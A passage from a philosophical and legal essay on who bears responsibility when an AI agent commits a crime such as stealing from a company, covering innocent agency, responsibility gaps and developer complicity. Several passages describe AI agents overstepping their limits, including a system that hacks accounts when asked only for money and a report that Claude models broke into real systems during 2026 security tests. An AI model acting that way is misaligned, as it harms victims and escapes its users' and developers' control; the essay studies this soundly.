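However, the code refers to the conduct of "another person", and an AI system is not a person in law. This is unlikely to help the user, because an AI that is not a person is presumably a tool, and criminals are answerable for what they do with tools. Abbott and Sarch (2019) point out that when someone strikes another person with a rock, the rock has not committed battery. They expect that courts could trace almost all crimes involving AI back to a person in this way, if someone used the system to commit a crime and the system functioned foreseeably.

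A court would not have to decide whether the AI has intentions. The Attorney-General's Department explains that the prosecution does not have to prove that the agent was innocent, only that the defendant procured the conduct. A few offences raise a separate problem because only certain people, such as public officials, can commit them.

Lawyers disagree about when courts need the doctrine of innocent agency. Alldridge (1992), in *Common Sense Innocent Agency and Causation*, replied to Williams that courts do not need it for cases that the law of complicity already covers. It may become more useful as AI agents start to employ people. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* describes a service through which agents can pay strangers to deliver items or photograph buildings. If the system in the running example hired an unsuspecting courier to collect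 a bank card, the user might be the only person with a guilty mind.

### Counting the tool's skill as the user's own

One could also argue that the theft was the user's own act because the skill was his too. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a person's mind can extend beyond the head. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. They argue that when he looks up a museum's address, the notebook does what memory does for other people, because he always carries it and trusts what he finds in it.

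Something similar may be true of skill. A passage in Leiter Reports (2011) describes hammering and skiing as extended bodily movements. On this view, moving the skis is part of what a skier does, rather than an effect of moving her legs. If an AI is to its user what skis are to a skier, the man in the running example stopped being a novice when he opened the program, and he hacked the company in the full sense of the word.

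This argument works better for experts. A programmer who reads each command that an agent proposes and corrects the bad ones uses the agent much as a skier uses her skis when she feels the snow through them and shifts her weight. The novice could not tell a good command from a bad one. He is more like a passenger who tells a taxi driver to take him to the station. The passenger goes there intentionally and is responsible for going, but he has not acquired the ability to drive.

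Innocent agency avoids this difficulty because it does not require the skill to belong to the user. It treats the AI as something separate that the user set in motion, whereas the extended-skill view treats the AI as part of the user.

### When the system chooses the means

At levels 1 and 2 of replacement, where the AI only informs or plans, the user carries out the theft himself, so we don't need the innocent agent doctrine to show that the act is his. He may rely on the system's advice as Otto relies on his notebook. His lack of skill matters mainly because it makes him quite likely to fail.

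Innocent agency fits best at level 3, where the user tells the system to break into the accounts and transfer the money. He intended both acts and brought them about. On the extended-skill view, he also committed them to the extent that the system kept to his plan, although he could not have checked its work.

At level 4, the man in the running example asks for the company's money and leaves the method open. He still meant to take what was not his, so he is the principal in the theft. It does not matter that he did not foresee the method, just as it did not matter in Michael that the mother expected the nurse, not a child, to give the poison. But the Australian rule requires a guilty state of mind for each element of the particular offence. If the system broke into the accounts instead of, for example, sending a false invoice, he may have lacked that state of mind for the separate crime of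 gaining access without permission.

Carro and Lagnado's user is in a very different position, because he asked only for money and the system hacked to get it. The system would not have hacked anything without his request, but he did not intentionally bring the hacking about, and he had no guilty state of mind. He resembles a mother who hands over a vial that she believes is medicine. The extended-skill view does not make the hacking intentional either, just as nobody would say that a skier went into the trees intentionally if the skis had steered themselves there.

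By Davidson's test, the user is still the agent of the break-in, because he intentionally typed the request that led to it. Under what is called the accordion effect, we can describe what he did as typing a request or as breaking into the accounts. We can also say that Peter killed a man by opening a door, even though Peter may have done nothing wrong.

The connection is weaker still at level 5, where the user wanted help with his household budget. Abbott and Sarch note that people are not generally criminally liable for harm that a reasonable person could not have foreseen.

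A user who set out to commit a crime has less protection. Abbott and Sarch imagine someone who creates an AI to steal financial information, but a programming error makes it shut down an electrical grid and disrupt hospital care. They compare him to a bank robber who trips an alarm, startling animals in a nearby zoo that break loose and trample pedestrians. The law has ways to hold the robber liable for those injuries even though he could not have foreseen them. The thief in the running example may therefore be held responsible for harmful methods he never imagined, while someone who made an innocent request would not.

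### Preferring not to know

Some users are hard to classify as thieves or as innocent. Suppose a man with $200 in savings tells an AI agent to turn it into $50,000 by Friday and says he doesn't want to hear how. He has not chosen a criminal method, and he can truthfully say he knew of none.

In law, wilful blindness means avoiding confirmation of what one already suspects. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that the person must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The law then treats that person much like someone who knew.

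The man very likely meets the belief condition, because he can hardly think there are many lawful ways to make so much money so fast. The condition about deliberate steps fits AI less well. Someone who hires a burglar usually has to make an effort not to hear the details, but an AI agent may perform thousands of operations its user never looks at, so the user can stay ignorant by doing nothing. Switching off the activity log, or telling the system to leave its methods out of its report, would be a deliberate step. Never opening the log arguably would not be, though a user who does this may be just as much to blame.

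Recklessness covers more of these users because it doesn't require any effort to stay ignorant. Abbott and Sarch define people as reckless if they act despite being aware of a substantial and unjustified risk that their conduct will cause a prohibited outcome. Negligence covers even more users, since it requires only that a reasonable person would have foreseen the harm and taken precautions, but Abbott and Sarch note that criminal punishment for negligence is more controversial.

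The man might reply that he only wanted the money and never aimed at theft. Anscombe considers a similar reply from the man at the pump, who knows that the water will poison the household but says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. On her criteria he does not poison them intentionally, because poisoning them is not part of his reason for pumping. But she also asks whether people can settle what their intentions are just by what they say. The man at the pump would have had the same job if the water had been clean, but the man who wants $50,000 by Friday needs a method that works. If he believes that only a crime will work, his request is hard to distinguish from an order to commit one.

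## Can the AI system bear any of the responsibility itself?

The doctrine of innocent agency assumes that whoever carries out a crime for someone else bears no guilt. This is clearly true of a five-year-old who is told to give someone poison, but less clearly true of an AI system that finds its own way into a company's accounts when it might have refused.

Most philosophers who have considered the question think AI systems cannot be responsible. According to Buddeberg's *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they hold that these systems lack freedom, higher-level intentionality (thoughts about their own thoughts) and the ability to act for reasons.

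### Testing an AI agent against the conditions

A moral agent is someone or something that can be responsible for what it does. Philosophers usually require that a moral agent can control its conduct, understand the reasons for and against it, and answer for it afterwards. Some also require consciousness.

Of the requirements for responsibility, control is the one that present AI agents come closest to meeting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Sullins counts a robot as significantly autonomous if no other agent directly controls it while it works. The system that robs the company overnight passes this test. At level 4 it also has alternatives, since it could have sent a false invoice instead of breaking in. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä object that a machine gets its capacities from engineers and programmers, which undermines its autonomy. But people also get their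 capacities from genes and an upbringing they did not choose, so the objection needs a reason why engineering undermines autonomy more. Perhaps it is that engineers can build a machine to make a particular decision. Developers of today's systems cannot do this reliably, which is largely why people worry about who is responsible for what those systems do.

Whether an AI system understands reasons is much more contentious. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, compares a person with a thermometer. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't one is mistaken, but a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature has only malfunctioned, because its reading means nothing to the thermometer and gets its meaning from the people who use it. Keshet thinks a language model's output has only this borrowed meaning. Responsible agents must be able to commit themselves to what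 they do and regard it as their own, which he argues requires thoughts that mean something to them. He concludes that language models are not responsible for anything.

The title of Keshet's paper refers to a separate argument, that variation in a language model's behaviour comes from randomness rather than choice. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and a sampling procedure then picks one, often at random. The same request may therefore produce a refusal on one run and a break-in on another. Keshet says the same of reasoning models, which may generate several candidate answers and select the most frequent without recognising them as competing reasons. He is right that randomness is not choice, but this does little to settle whether a model acts for reasons. Developers can make a model always take the most probable word, and the question would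 be just as hard to answer.

Keshet's conclusion therefore depends on his claim about meaning. He argues that a system trained only on text knows words only through other words, and that adding images or sound has so far helped little. An agent attacking a computer network also gets feedback from the world, since a password either works or fails. Feedback alone does not prove understanding, because a thermostat gets feedback too. But the philosophers whom *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) calls "accommodating" would say that a system whose functional organisation is complex enough could have the rationality and judgment that moral agency requires, however it was trained.

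An easier test is whether the system's behaviour changes when the reasons change. Kaiserman's hypnotised man fails it, since he would divert the trolley whatever the reasons against doing so. Suppose a system refuses to break into a company's accounts, but agrees when the user proves that the company hired him to test its defences. If a person changed their mind because of that proof, we would say they had a good reason. Sceptics reply that the system acted in accordance with a reason rather than for one, and there is no agreed way to tell which it did from the outside.

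Answering for one's conduct involves more than explaining it. According to Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024), people who answer for a harm say what good they saw in acting as they did, whereas an eyewitness only reports what happened. They may also have to apologise, or assure the victim that they meant no harm. An AI agent can produce an explanation and an apology in seconds. But if someone asked the same system again in a new conversation, it might give a different explanation or a denial, and it is unclear what would make any of these the system's own answer. Keshet thinks nothing would, because a language model has no standpoint from which to endorse or disown its outputs.

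Consciousness matters most to philosophers who tie responsibility to blame and punishment. Carissa Véliz calls computers "moral zombies" because they may act like moral agents but feel nothing. Lauwaert and Oimann argue that present machines can't be responsible because blame cannot affect them. They add that feeling is not enough, since a dog can feel pain but we don't hold it responsible for knocking over a vase. To show that machines might one day have feelings, they imagine a scientist who replaces a person's cells one by one with microchips that do the same work. If the person still feels pain after every cell has been replaced, then a body made of chips can feel pain.

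### The case for some machine responsibility

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that artificial agents can be accountable without being responsible. They too compare such agents with dogs, which we train or punish without thinking them morally responsible for rescuing someone or wrecking a sofa. On their view, an artificial agent qualifies for the same treatment if we can usefully describe it as interactive, autonomous and adaptive. People can then modify or delete an agent that behaves badly without first working out which human was at fault.

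This is sensible advice after the theft, when the system may rob someone else. However, Floridi and Sanders deliberately separate accountability from responsibility, so they give no reason to think the system deserves blame. Deborah Johnson, another philosopher in the Stanford Encyclopedia's survey, worries that treating programs as moral agents will draw attention away from the people who make and deploy them. She argues that whatever purposes a program has come from its designers and users. Her argument fits level 3 well, but at level 4 neither the user nor the developer chose the break-in.

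Some philosophers think that a machine can have intentions of its own. Daniel Dennett calls something an intentional system if we can predict what it does by assuming that it is rational and has beliefs and desires. The system in the running example qualifies. If the company changes its passwords, the best prediction is that the system will try another way in, because it "wants" the money and "believes" that the old passwords no longer work. On this view, the system broke into the accounts intentionally, as a cat intentionally catches a bird. But we don't blame cats, and Dennett wrote in 1997 that responsibility also requires a system to reflect on its own beliefs and desires, as the computer HAL does in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Current systems produce text about their own goals, but this could be either reflection or an imitation of it.

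Companies may be a closer comparison than cats. A company has no nervous system, yet customers resent it and courts fine it, and few people think this is confused. If a company can be responsible without being conscious, perhaps an AI system can too. Llorca Albareda (2025) argues in *Uncovering the gap* that the problem of responsibility for AI reduces to one of two older problems, depending on how we think of AI agency. One is how to sort out what each of many people contributed, and the other is whether a collective can be responsible.

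Companies are made up of people. When a court fines a company, shareholders lose money and managers may lose their jobs, and they can understand why. An AI system has no members who could understand a reprimand, and it normally owns nothing that a court could take. Its developer has both members and assets, so comparing AI systems with group agents such as companies better supports holding the developer responsible as a company than holding its product responsible.

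### Why punishing a machine is difficult

Sparrow (2007) argues in *Killer Robots* that we can hold a machine responsible only if we can imagine punishing it. We might dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but he thinks none of this is punishment unless the robot suffers. The suffering must also matter to us morally. If the robot later turned out to be innocent, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged it.

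Suppose the developer deletes the system blamed for robbing the company, and investigators then discover that a different program took the money. The developer may regret losing a good product, but few people would think it owed the system an apology. By Sparrow's test, the deletion was closer to recalling a product than to punishing someone. He adds that a robot capable of being punished would be a full moral person. An army would have to care as much about losing such robots as about losing its soldiers, so it could not use the robots to spare them.

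The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* replies that human guilt is partly a mechanism for correcting errors, because it makes people revise their picture of situations in which they chose wrongly. It argues that a machine could have a mechanism that does the same. Daniel Tigard similarly suggests that AI systems might one day learn from the consequences of their harmful behaviour. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, object that even if future machines become moral agents, this does not help with the harm machines do now.

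Correcting a machine is also different from blaming it. The developer could retrain the system after the theft, and it might never take part in another one. But the developer could retrain it in the same way if it had done nothing wrong and the company merely wanted a different product. When victims blame a wrongdoer, they usually want the wrongdoer to recognise the wrong, and that recognition is missing in both cases.

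### The responsibility gap

If the system cannot be responsible and nobody could control what it did, it may seem that nobody is responsible. Matthias (2004) named this problem in *The responsibility gap*. His argument has five steps.

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely between alternatives.
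2. The manufacturer normally hands control to the operator by specifying how the machine behaves. If someone burns down their house with an ordinary candle, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
3. A machine that learns can change the rules it follows while it is in use, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict everything it will do.
4. For some of what the machine does, therefore, nobody has enough control to deserve blame.
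5. Society must either stop using such machines, which Matthias thinks unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

One of his examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting, which costs the business a lot of money. The lift learns by trial and error, so its makers cannot eliminate mistakes without eliminating the learning.

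Sparrow reaches a similar conclusion about weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He thinks it would be unfair to blame the programmers, who may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and who no more control its decisions than parents control those of their grown-up children. He also thinks it becomes less fair to blame the officer who sent the aircraft as it makes more of its own choices. An officer can be blamed for artillery shells that go astray, but shells do not choose their targets. Since nobody can punish the aircraft either, Sparrow concludes that nobody can fairly be held responsible. He argues that using such weapons is therefore wrong, because someone must be able to answer for every death in war.

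He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but understand too little to be responsible. An AI agent may be in the same position. This explains how taking decisions away from humans could reduce their responsibility without making the machine responsible.

Neither argument excuses the thief in the running example. Matthias and Sparrow discuss outcomes that none of the humans involved wanted, but the thief wanted the company's money and got it. A responsibility gap is more plausible if the user asked for money with no crime in mind, or only wanted help with a household budget. The argument might also excuse the developer, which did not want any of these thefts.

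However, two of Matthias's footnotes make it harder to excuse the developer. In one, he allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers, though he considers this separate from responsibility for the delay. In the other, he dismisses statistical predictions because they cannot guarantee that a particular machine will work. But a manufacturer that knows how often a machine fails can decide whether to sell it without knowing which customers will be affected. Similarly, a developer that expects some users to attempt theft, and knows how often its safeguards fail, knows enough to decide whether to release the system.

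### Is there really a gap?

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle that she can neither control nor predict. She makes no effort to identify the risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders. She is plainly responsible, and the vehicle's unpredictability doesn't excuse her because it was a reason to take more care. Königs concludes that a responsibility gap can arise only when nobody was careless or malicious, and he challenges those who believe in such gaps to say when that happens.

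A developer might test its system thoroughly, block every kind of theft that a reasonable company would think of, and still miss one. It might be blameless for that theft. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept such cases because bridges, too, sometimes collapse without anyone being at fault. In their view, engineers must keep the risk as low as is feasible and not expose anyone to an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that the hard question is whether we can set standards of reasonable care for AI as we do for bridges, and that this view assumes we can.

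Kiener goes further than Königs and argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility. His main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver would be callous to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the driver owes them an answer because he caused the death and, like every driver, had a duty to guard against such accidents. If a self-driving lorry kills the child, its engineers, testers and owner may all owe an answer for the same reason, however small their contributions.

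However, Kiener's driver does not deserve blame, and owing an answer does not mean owing compensation. Many people can therefore owe an answer while the gap that worried Matthias remains. For example, a dozen careful engineers might give the company explanations, and it might still have nobody to blame.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci avoid some of this confusion by distinguishing four gaps.

- A culpability gap occurs when nobody deserves blame for a harm.
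- A moral accountability gap occurs when people cannot explain to each other what they did and why. Their example is a doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that came from an AI system.
- A public accountability gap occurs when citizens cannot get an explanation of a public agency's decision, for instance because a private contractor built the software.
- An active responsibility gap occurs when the people who design or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

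The novice's theft leaves no culpability gap, since he is to blame. But he cannot explain how the money left the account, and perhaps the developer's engineers can't either, so there may well be a gap in moral accountability. If those engineers think that what users do with the system is not their concern, there was also an active responsibility gap before the theft. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that bureaucracies and companies produced responsibility gaps long before machines could learn. Closing one gap may leave the others open, since convicting the thief would not explain how the money left the account.

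### Taking responsibility in advance

Other philosophers propose that someone should volunteer to fill the gap. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggest that a person in high office could give a "blank check", agreeing in advance to accept responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* examines whether people can take responsibility for harm just by declaring it. In a related proposal, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard call the decision to use an autonomous weapon a "moral gambit". They argue that people who know the weapon may go wrong and use it anyway are responsible if it does.

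Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke reject both ideas. They regard the blank check as a form of scapegoating. Against the moral gambit, they point out that a tourist who knows that muggings happen is not responsible for being mugged. This is a poor comparison, because the tourist is the one who gets hurt, while a developer that releases a system capable of theft mostly puts other people's money at risk.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke propose holding the user responsible. They argue that society grants freedom of action only to those who can respect other people's rights and take the blame for violating them. A machine can do neither, so it has no right to act freely, and a user who sends it out lends it his own right. This rule suits a user who intends to steal, but it is hard on one who asked for help with a budget and would have to answer for a theft he could not have imagined. They also expect the rule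 to encourage companies to make safer machines. That may work when customers want to avoid trouble, but a customer who wants to steal is unlikely to demand a system that refuses to help.

### What follows if the system bears none

If the system bears no moral responsibility for the theft, that does not make the user or the developer more responsible, because responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided among them. Matthias describes a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, neither the technician nor anyone else is responsible, and society bears the loss.

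Holding the user and the developer responsible therefore requires a separate reason for each. There is an obvious reason to hold the thief responsible, since he meant to take the money and gave the order. The user who wanted a household budget isn't responsible on those grounds, and there is no other reason to blame him unless he ignored a warning.

Kiener's two conditions are a useful test for the developer. The developer contributed to the theft by releasing the system, and it very plausibly had a duty to guard against such thefts, so it owes the company an answer. To deserve blame as well, it must have been careless or worse. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* claims that users remain responsible for foreseeable actions, but it assumes that nobody created the model for malicious purposes or hid a backdoor in it. A developer that did either would deserve blame for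 doing so, and the thief would be no less to blame.

When neither the user nor the developer has done anything wrong, nobody is to blame. The law can still make someone pay, but only for a reason other than blame.

### Choosing badly and being to blame

We can judge what a system did without deciding whether it is a moral agent. A chess program that gives away its queen has made a bad move, but we don't blame the program. Keshet denies that language models can be responsible but accepts that we can assess their outputs for correctness, and even by moral standards.

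When Claude models broke into real systems during security tests in 2026, their developer, Anthropic, concluded that they had pursued their tasks recklessly. A reckless person is aware of the risk, but calling an AI system reckless may mean only that it carried on despite strong evidence that it was doing real damage. A system with no awareness could do that, so the description does not show that the system is to blame. People sometimes blame AI systems, as mock jurors have done, but that does not show that the systems are to blame either.

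Developers can use talk of a system's choices as an excuse, just as they can use the word "autonomous". For this reason, a feature on AIhub, a website about AI research, warns against calling functional independence moral agency. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for autonomous agents could become too diffuse to have any force. A developer who says that its system "decided" to rob the company may be describing level 4 accurately, but that doesn't explain why the developer released a system that makes such decisions.

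A report that a system chose badly may strengthen the case against its developer. Once a developer has found that its system tends to disregard signs of real harm, it can no longer claim that the next similar incident was unforeseeable.

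## When does supplying the skill make the developer an accomplice?

If a developer could foresee that people would use its system to steal, it may be at fault for failing to guard against that. Being an accomplice is more serious, because an accomplice is responsible for the theft itself. Many legal systems convict a person of theft for helping a thief.

Very little help can make someone an accomplice. *Against Accomplice Liability* (Kaiserman, 2021) lists rulings under which a woman who holds a thief's baby while he empties a cash register is guilty of theft, and someone who brings a bootlegger lunch so that he can keep working is guilty of making bootleg liquor. The developer in the running example contributed far more, since its system did all the technical work. Whether it is an accomplice depends mainly on what it knew and wanted, and on whether anyone committed a crime to which it could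 be an accomplice.

### Making a difference through someone else

In *Complicity and Causality*, Gardner (2007) argues that principals and accomplices both make a causal difference, but accomplices make theirs through principals. Someone who pays a hitman causes the victim's death through him, but the hitman is the killer. Gardner defines killing, roughly, as causing a death other than by contributing to a killing by someone else. By this definition, a parent who goes away for a month and leaves a toddler locked in the house to starve has killed the child, but a parent who fails to stop someone else from poisoning the child has not, though that parent may be complicit in the poisoning.

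Gardner calls such acts "nonproxyable", meaning that nobody can commit them by contributing to what another person does. The legal scholar Sanford Kadish coined the word for acts such as eating, and Gardner extends it to torture, coercion, deceit and many other acts.

Releasing the system led to the theft only because the user chose to ask for it, so on this account the developer can be an accomplice to the theft but not a principal in it. The system acted after the user did, but that doesn't change this conclusion as long as the system is not a responsible agent. If it were one, and if hacking is nonproxyable, meaning that no one can do it through another agent, the system would be the hacker, and the user and the developer would both be accomplices to the hacking.

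Michael Moore, another philosopher of law, thinks the category of accomplice is superfluous because he holds that if x causes y and y causes z, then x causes z. On this view, anyone who causes a thief to steal has caused the theft, and a court could convict them as a principal. Gardner (2008), in *Moore on Complicity and Causality*, accepts only the weaker principle that if x contributes to y and y contributes to z, then x contributes to z. Causing something is only one way of contributing to it. Moore objects that scientists recognise no difference in kind between direct and indirect contributions. Gardner replies that the experimental sciences do not study people as agents who act for reasons, so we should not look to those sciences for differences between the things such agents do.

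Failing to prevent a wrong can also count as contributing to it. Gardner is sympathetic to the view that we should care about other people's wrongs as much as our own. He thinks we are usually right to give them less attention, but only because we are in a worse position to stop them. That excuse is weaker for a developer that runs its system on its own computers, since every request passes through them and the developer can make the system refuse. A developer that lets people download its system gives up this control, so it has to justify releasing the system at all.

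### Taking part without making a difference

Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people can be accountable for a harm they made no difference to, if they intentionally took part in what a group did. He discusses the airmen who bombed Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft were involved that the city would still have burned with one fewer, yet each airman took part in burning it.

On this theory, an ordinary developer is not an accomplice to the theft, even if its system did much of the work, because it never meant to take part in one. A friend who sent the thief a way to bypass the system's safeguards would be an accomplice, even if the thief didn't need it. The theory may matter more for responsibility within the company. If releasing the system was itself wrong, an engineer who worked on the launch could be accountable for the release, even if her colleagues would have released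 the system without her.

*Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* (2013) defends the causal requirement that Kutz drops. A person's act can be among the causes of a harm even if it made no difference, like a vote on Kaiserman's committee. The paper adds that holding people to account assumes that their acts help to explain the harm. The friend's unused trick does not help to explain the theft. Gardner would say that the friend tried to help and failed, which may be morally wrong but is not complicity, just as attempted murder is not murder.

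### A formula for complicity

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree in their book *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online account of the book, gives their formula as

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

where CB is how much blame a contributor deserves for being complicit. The other terms are:

- BF, the badness factor: how bad the principal's wrong is.
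- RF, the responsibility factor: whether the contributor acted voluntarily, knew about the contribution, and knew that it was wrong.
- CF, the contribution factor: how central the contribution was, how close it came to the harm in the causal chain, whether the contributor could reverse it, when it happened, and how far the contributor made the plan or went along with it.
- SP, shared purpose: how far the contributor wanted what the wrongdoer wanted.

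The figures below are invented. They run from 0 to 1, and the theft has a badness of 0.5.

| Contributor | RF | CF | SP | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer whose system only informs the thief | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Developer whose system carries out the theft | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.16 |
| The same developer, if its staff know about this thief and let him continue | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Company that builds a hacking system for thieves | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.99 |

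With these numbers, the developer's blame quadruples when its system moves from giving information to carrying out the theft, and more than doubles again when its staff know what is going on. The largest increase comes when the developer shares the thief's purpose. This is partly a result of the formula, in which neither the badness of the wrong nor the size of the contribution affects the second term.

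Oddly, Lepora and Goodin's formula adds as much blame for sharing the wrongdoer's purpose in a case of shoplifting as in a massacre. It also gives a score above zero to someone who admires the thief but does nothing for him. Lepora and Goodin don't count people who contribute nothing as complicit, so the formula makes sense only for people who contributed.

### Dropping the category

Kaiserman thinks the law should stop convicting people as accomplices. In one of his cases, a trader sells a man a gun, knowing that he wants it to kill someone. The trader doesn't particularly want the victim to die, but English law makes her guilty of murder, as if she had fired the gun. In a survey Kaiserman cites, nearly 80 per cent of respondents thought murder charges were inappropriate for those who help or encourage others to kill.

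He objects that the law takes too little account of how much someone helped, and that it makes the helper's guilt depend on the principal's. He mainly objects to convicting people of crimes they did not commit. He proposes new crimes of contributing to the causing of a harm, with longer sentences for larger contributions. These crimes would apply equally whether the contribution ran through another person, a machine or a faulty brake.

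This would suit AI cases well, because a court could judge the developer without deciding what kind of thing the system is. But the developer would still have to be culpable, and the court would need a way to estimate how much the developer contributed. Kaiserman also admits that the line between causing a harm and contributing 99 per cent to causing it is somewhat arbitrary.

### Wanting the crime or knowing about it

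American courts have long disagreed about whether an accomplice must want the crime to succeed or need only know about it. In *United States v. Peoni* (1938), Peoni sold counterfeit notes to Regno, who sold them to Dorsey. The prosecution argued that Peoni was an accomplice to Dorsey's possession of the notes. Judge Learned Hand disagreed, because Peoni had no stake in what Dorsey did. An accomplice, he wrote, must take part in the crime as "something that he wishes to bring about".

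Two years later, the Fourth Circuit took the opposite view in *Backun v. United States* (1940). Backun sold stolen silverware to Zucker, knowing that Zucker would take it from New York to sell to pawnshops in the South. Moving stolen goods worth $5,000 or more across state lines was a federal crime. Judge Parker wrote that a seller who knows the buyer will use the goods to commit a serious crime is an accomplice, because he could refuse to sell. He gave the example of someone who sells a gun knowing that the buyer will use it for murder, and who cannot escape conviction by showing that he charged the full price.

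The judge did not strictly need this rule, since there was evidence that Backun wanted Zucker to take the silver south. The court ordered a new trial because the prosecution had not proved that the stolen silver was worth $5,000.

A developer that would prefer its customers not to steal is not an accomplice under Hand's test. Parker's test seems riskier for the developer, but it is probably not an accomplice under that test either until somebody at the company learns that a particular user plans to steal. Backun knew what one particular buyer was going to do, whereas the developer knows only that some of its users will steal, as a hardware shop knows that some burglars will use its crowbars.

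### Suppliers with millions of customers

The U.S. Supreme Court has leaned towards Hand's view in recent cases about companies that supply the general public. *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an attack on an Istanbul nightclub in which a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a law that makes people liable for knowingly giving substantial assistance to an act of terrorism. The family alleged that the companies knew ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their platforms and failed to stop it.

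The Court ruled for the companies. They had treated ISIS like any other user, and the family did not allege that ISIS had used the platforms to plan the attack. The Court held that liability requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong. It added that courts should weigh the help and the helper's knowledge together, so the less substantial the help, the more knowledge or intent the victim must prove. When the help is direct and extraordinary, courts can more easily infer that the helper knowingly took part.

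The Court contrasted the companies with Linda Hamilton, who lived with a burglar and kept the books for his sales of stolen goods. In *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), an appeals court held her liable for a murder he committed during a burglary, although she was not there and may not have known about it. She had knowingly helped him turn stolen goods into money, and violence was a foreseeable risk of his burglaries.

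The Court left room for liability when a supplier provides a routine service in an unusual way, or sells something so dangerous that selling it to a terrorist group amounts to helping with an attack. Its example was a drug wholesaler that sold a doctor unusually large quantities of morphine over a long period. In 1943 the U.S. Supreme Court had upheld the wholesaler's conspiracy conviction, because a jury could infer that the wholesaler knew the doctor was selling the drug illegally and meant to cooperate with him.

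Supplying a dangerous product does not by itself make the supplier an accomplice. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico sued American gun manufacturers for supplying dealers who, it said, sold guns to traffickers. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers assisted, and because the manufacturers treated rogue dealers the same as honest ones.

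The Court went further for copyright in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music* (2026). Cox provides internet access, and it had received notice of more than 160,000 cases of subscribers illegally copying music. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion, but the Supreme Court unanimously threw out the claim. It held that Cox had neither induced the copying nor provided a service tailored to it (SCOTUSblog, *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, 2026). Ochoa (2026) notes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seems to have rejected an older standard under which knowledge plus a material contribution was enough for liability.

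Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that Cox was not liable but objected that the majority's ruling "needlessly curtails secondary liability", as Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026) reports. The law firm Knobbe Martens, in *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability* (2026), sees potential implications for generative AI services. The rule would protect a developer whose system robbed a company only if a court extended it beyond copyright. Accomplice claims would then pose little risk to the developer of a general-purpose system, but considerable risk to a business that sold a system built for break-ins.

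### Help made to order

Twitter's software carried a terrorist's post the same way it carried a recipe. The system in the running example worked out how to rob a particular company, tried passwords and changed its approach when they failed. That looks more like help tailored to one crime than the sale of a general-purpose tool.

Under *State v. Scott*, an older Connecticut case that the Fourth Circuit quoted, a tradesman who knowingly supplies tools for a particular burglary can be a party to it, even if he sells thousands of the same tools to honest customers. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* draws a similar distinction. A researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm contributes to later abuses of it, but consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are co-principals.

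A developer could answer that it built one system and offers it to everyone on the same terms. In *Taamneh*, the platforms' recommendation algorithms also gave each user something different, but the Court still treated them as part of the general infrastructure. It reasoned that the algorithms matched content to users whatever the content was.

This answer is weaker for AI systems. The platforms passed on material that ISIS had made, while an AI system produces the help itself. Most developers also train their systems to refuse some requests, so the systems do not treat a request for help with a theft like a request for a recipe. But a developer that trained its system to refuse to help with thefts clearly did not want this one to happen, so the failed safeguard may be evidence of carelessness but hardly of a wish to help.

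The help was therefore specific to this theft, but the developer's knowledge was not. By the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Taamneh*, such direct help should reduce how much knowledge the victim has to prove, though the victim must still prove some. The law does not treat tools as having knowledge, so the company would have to show what people at the developer knew.

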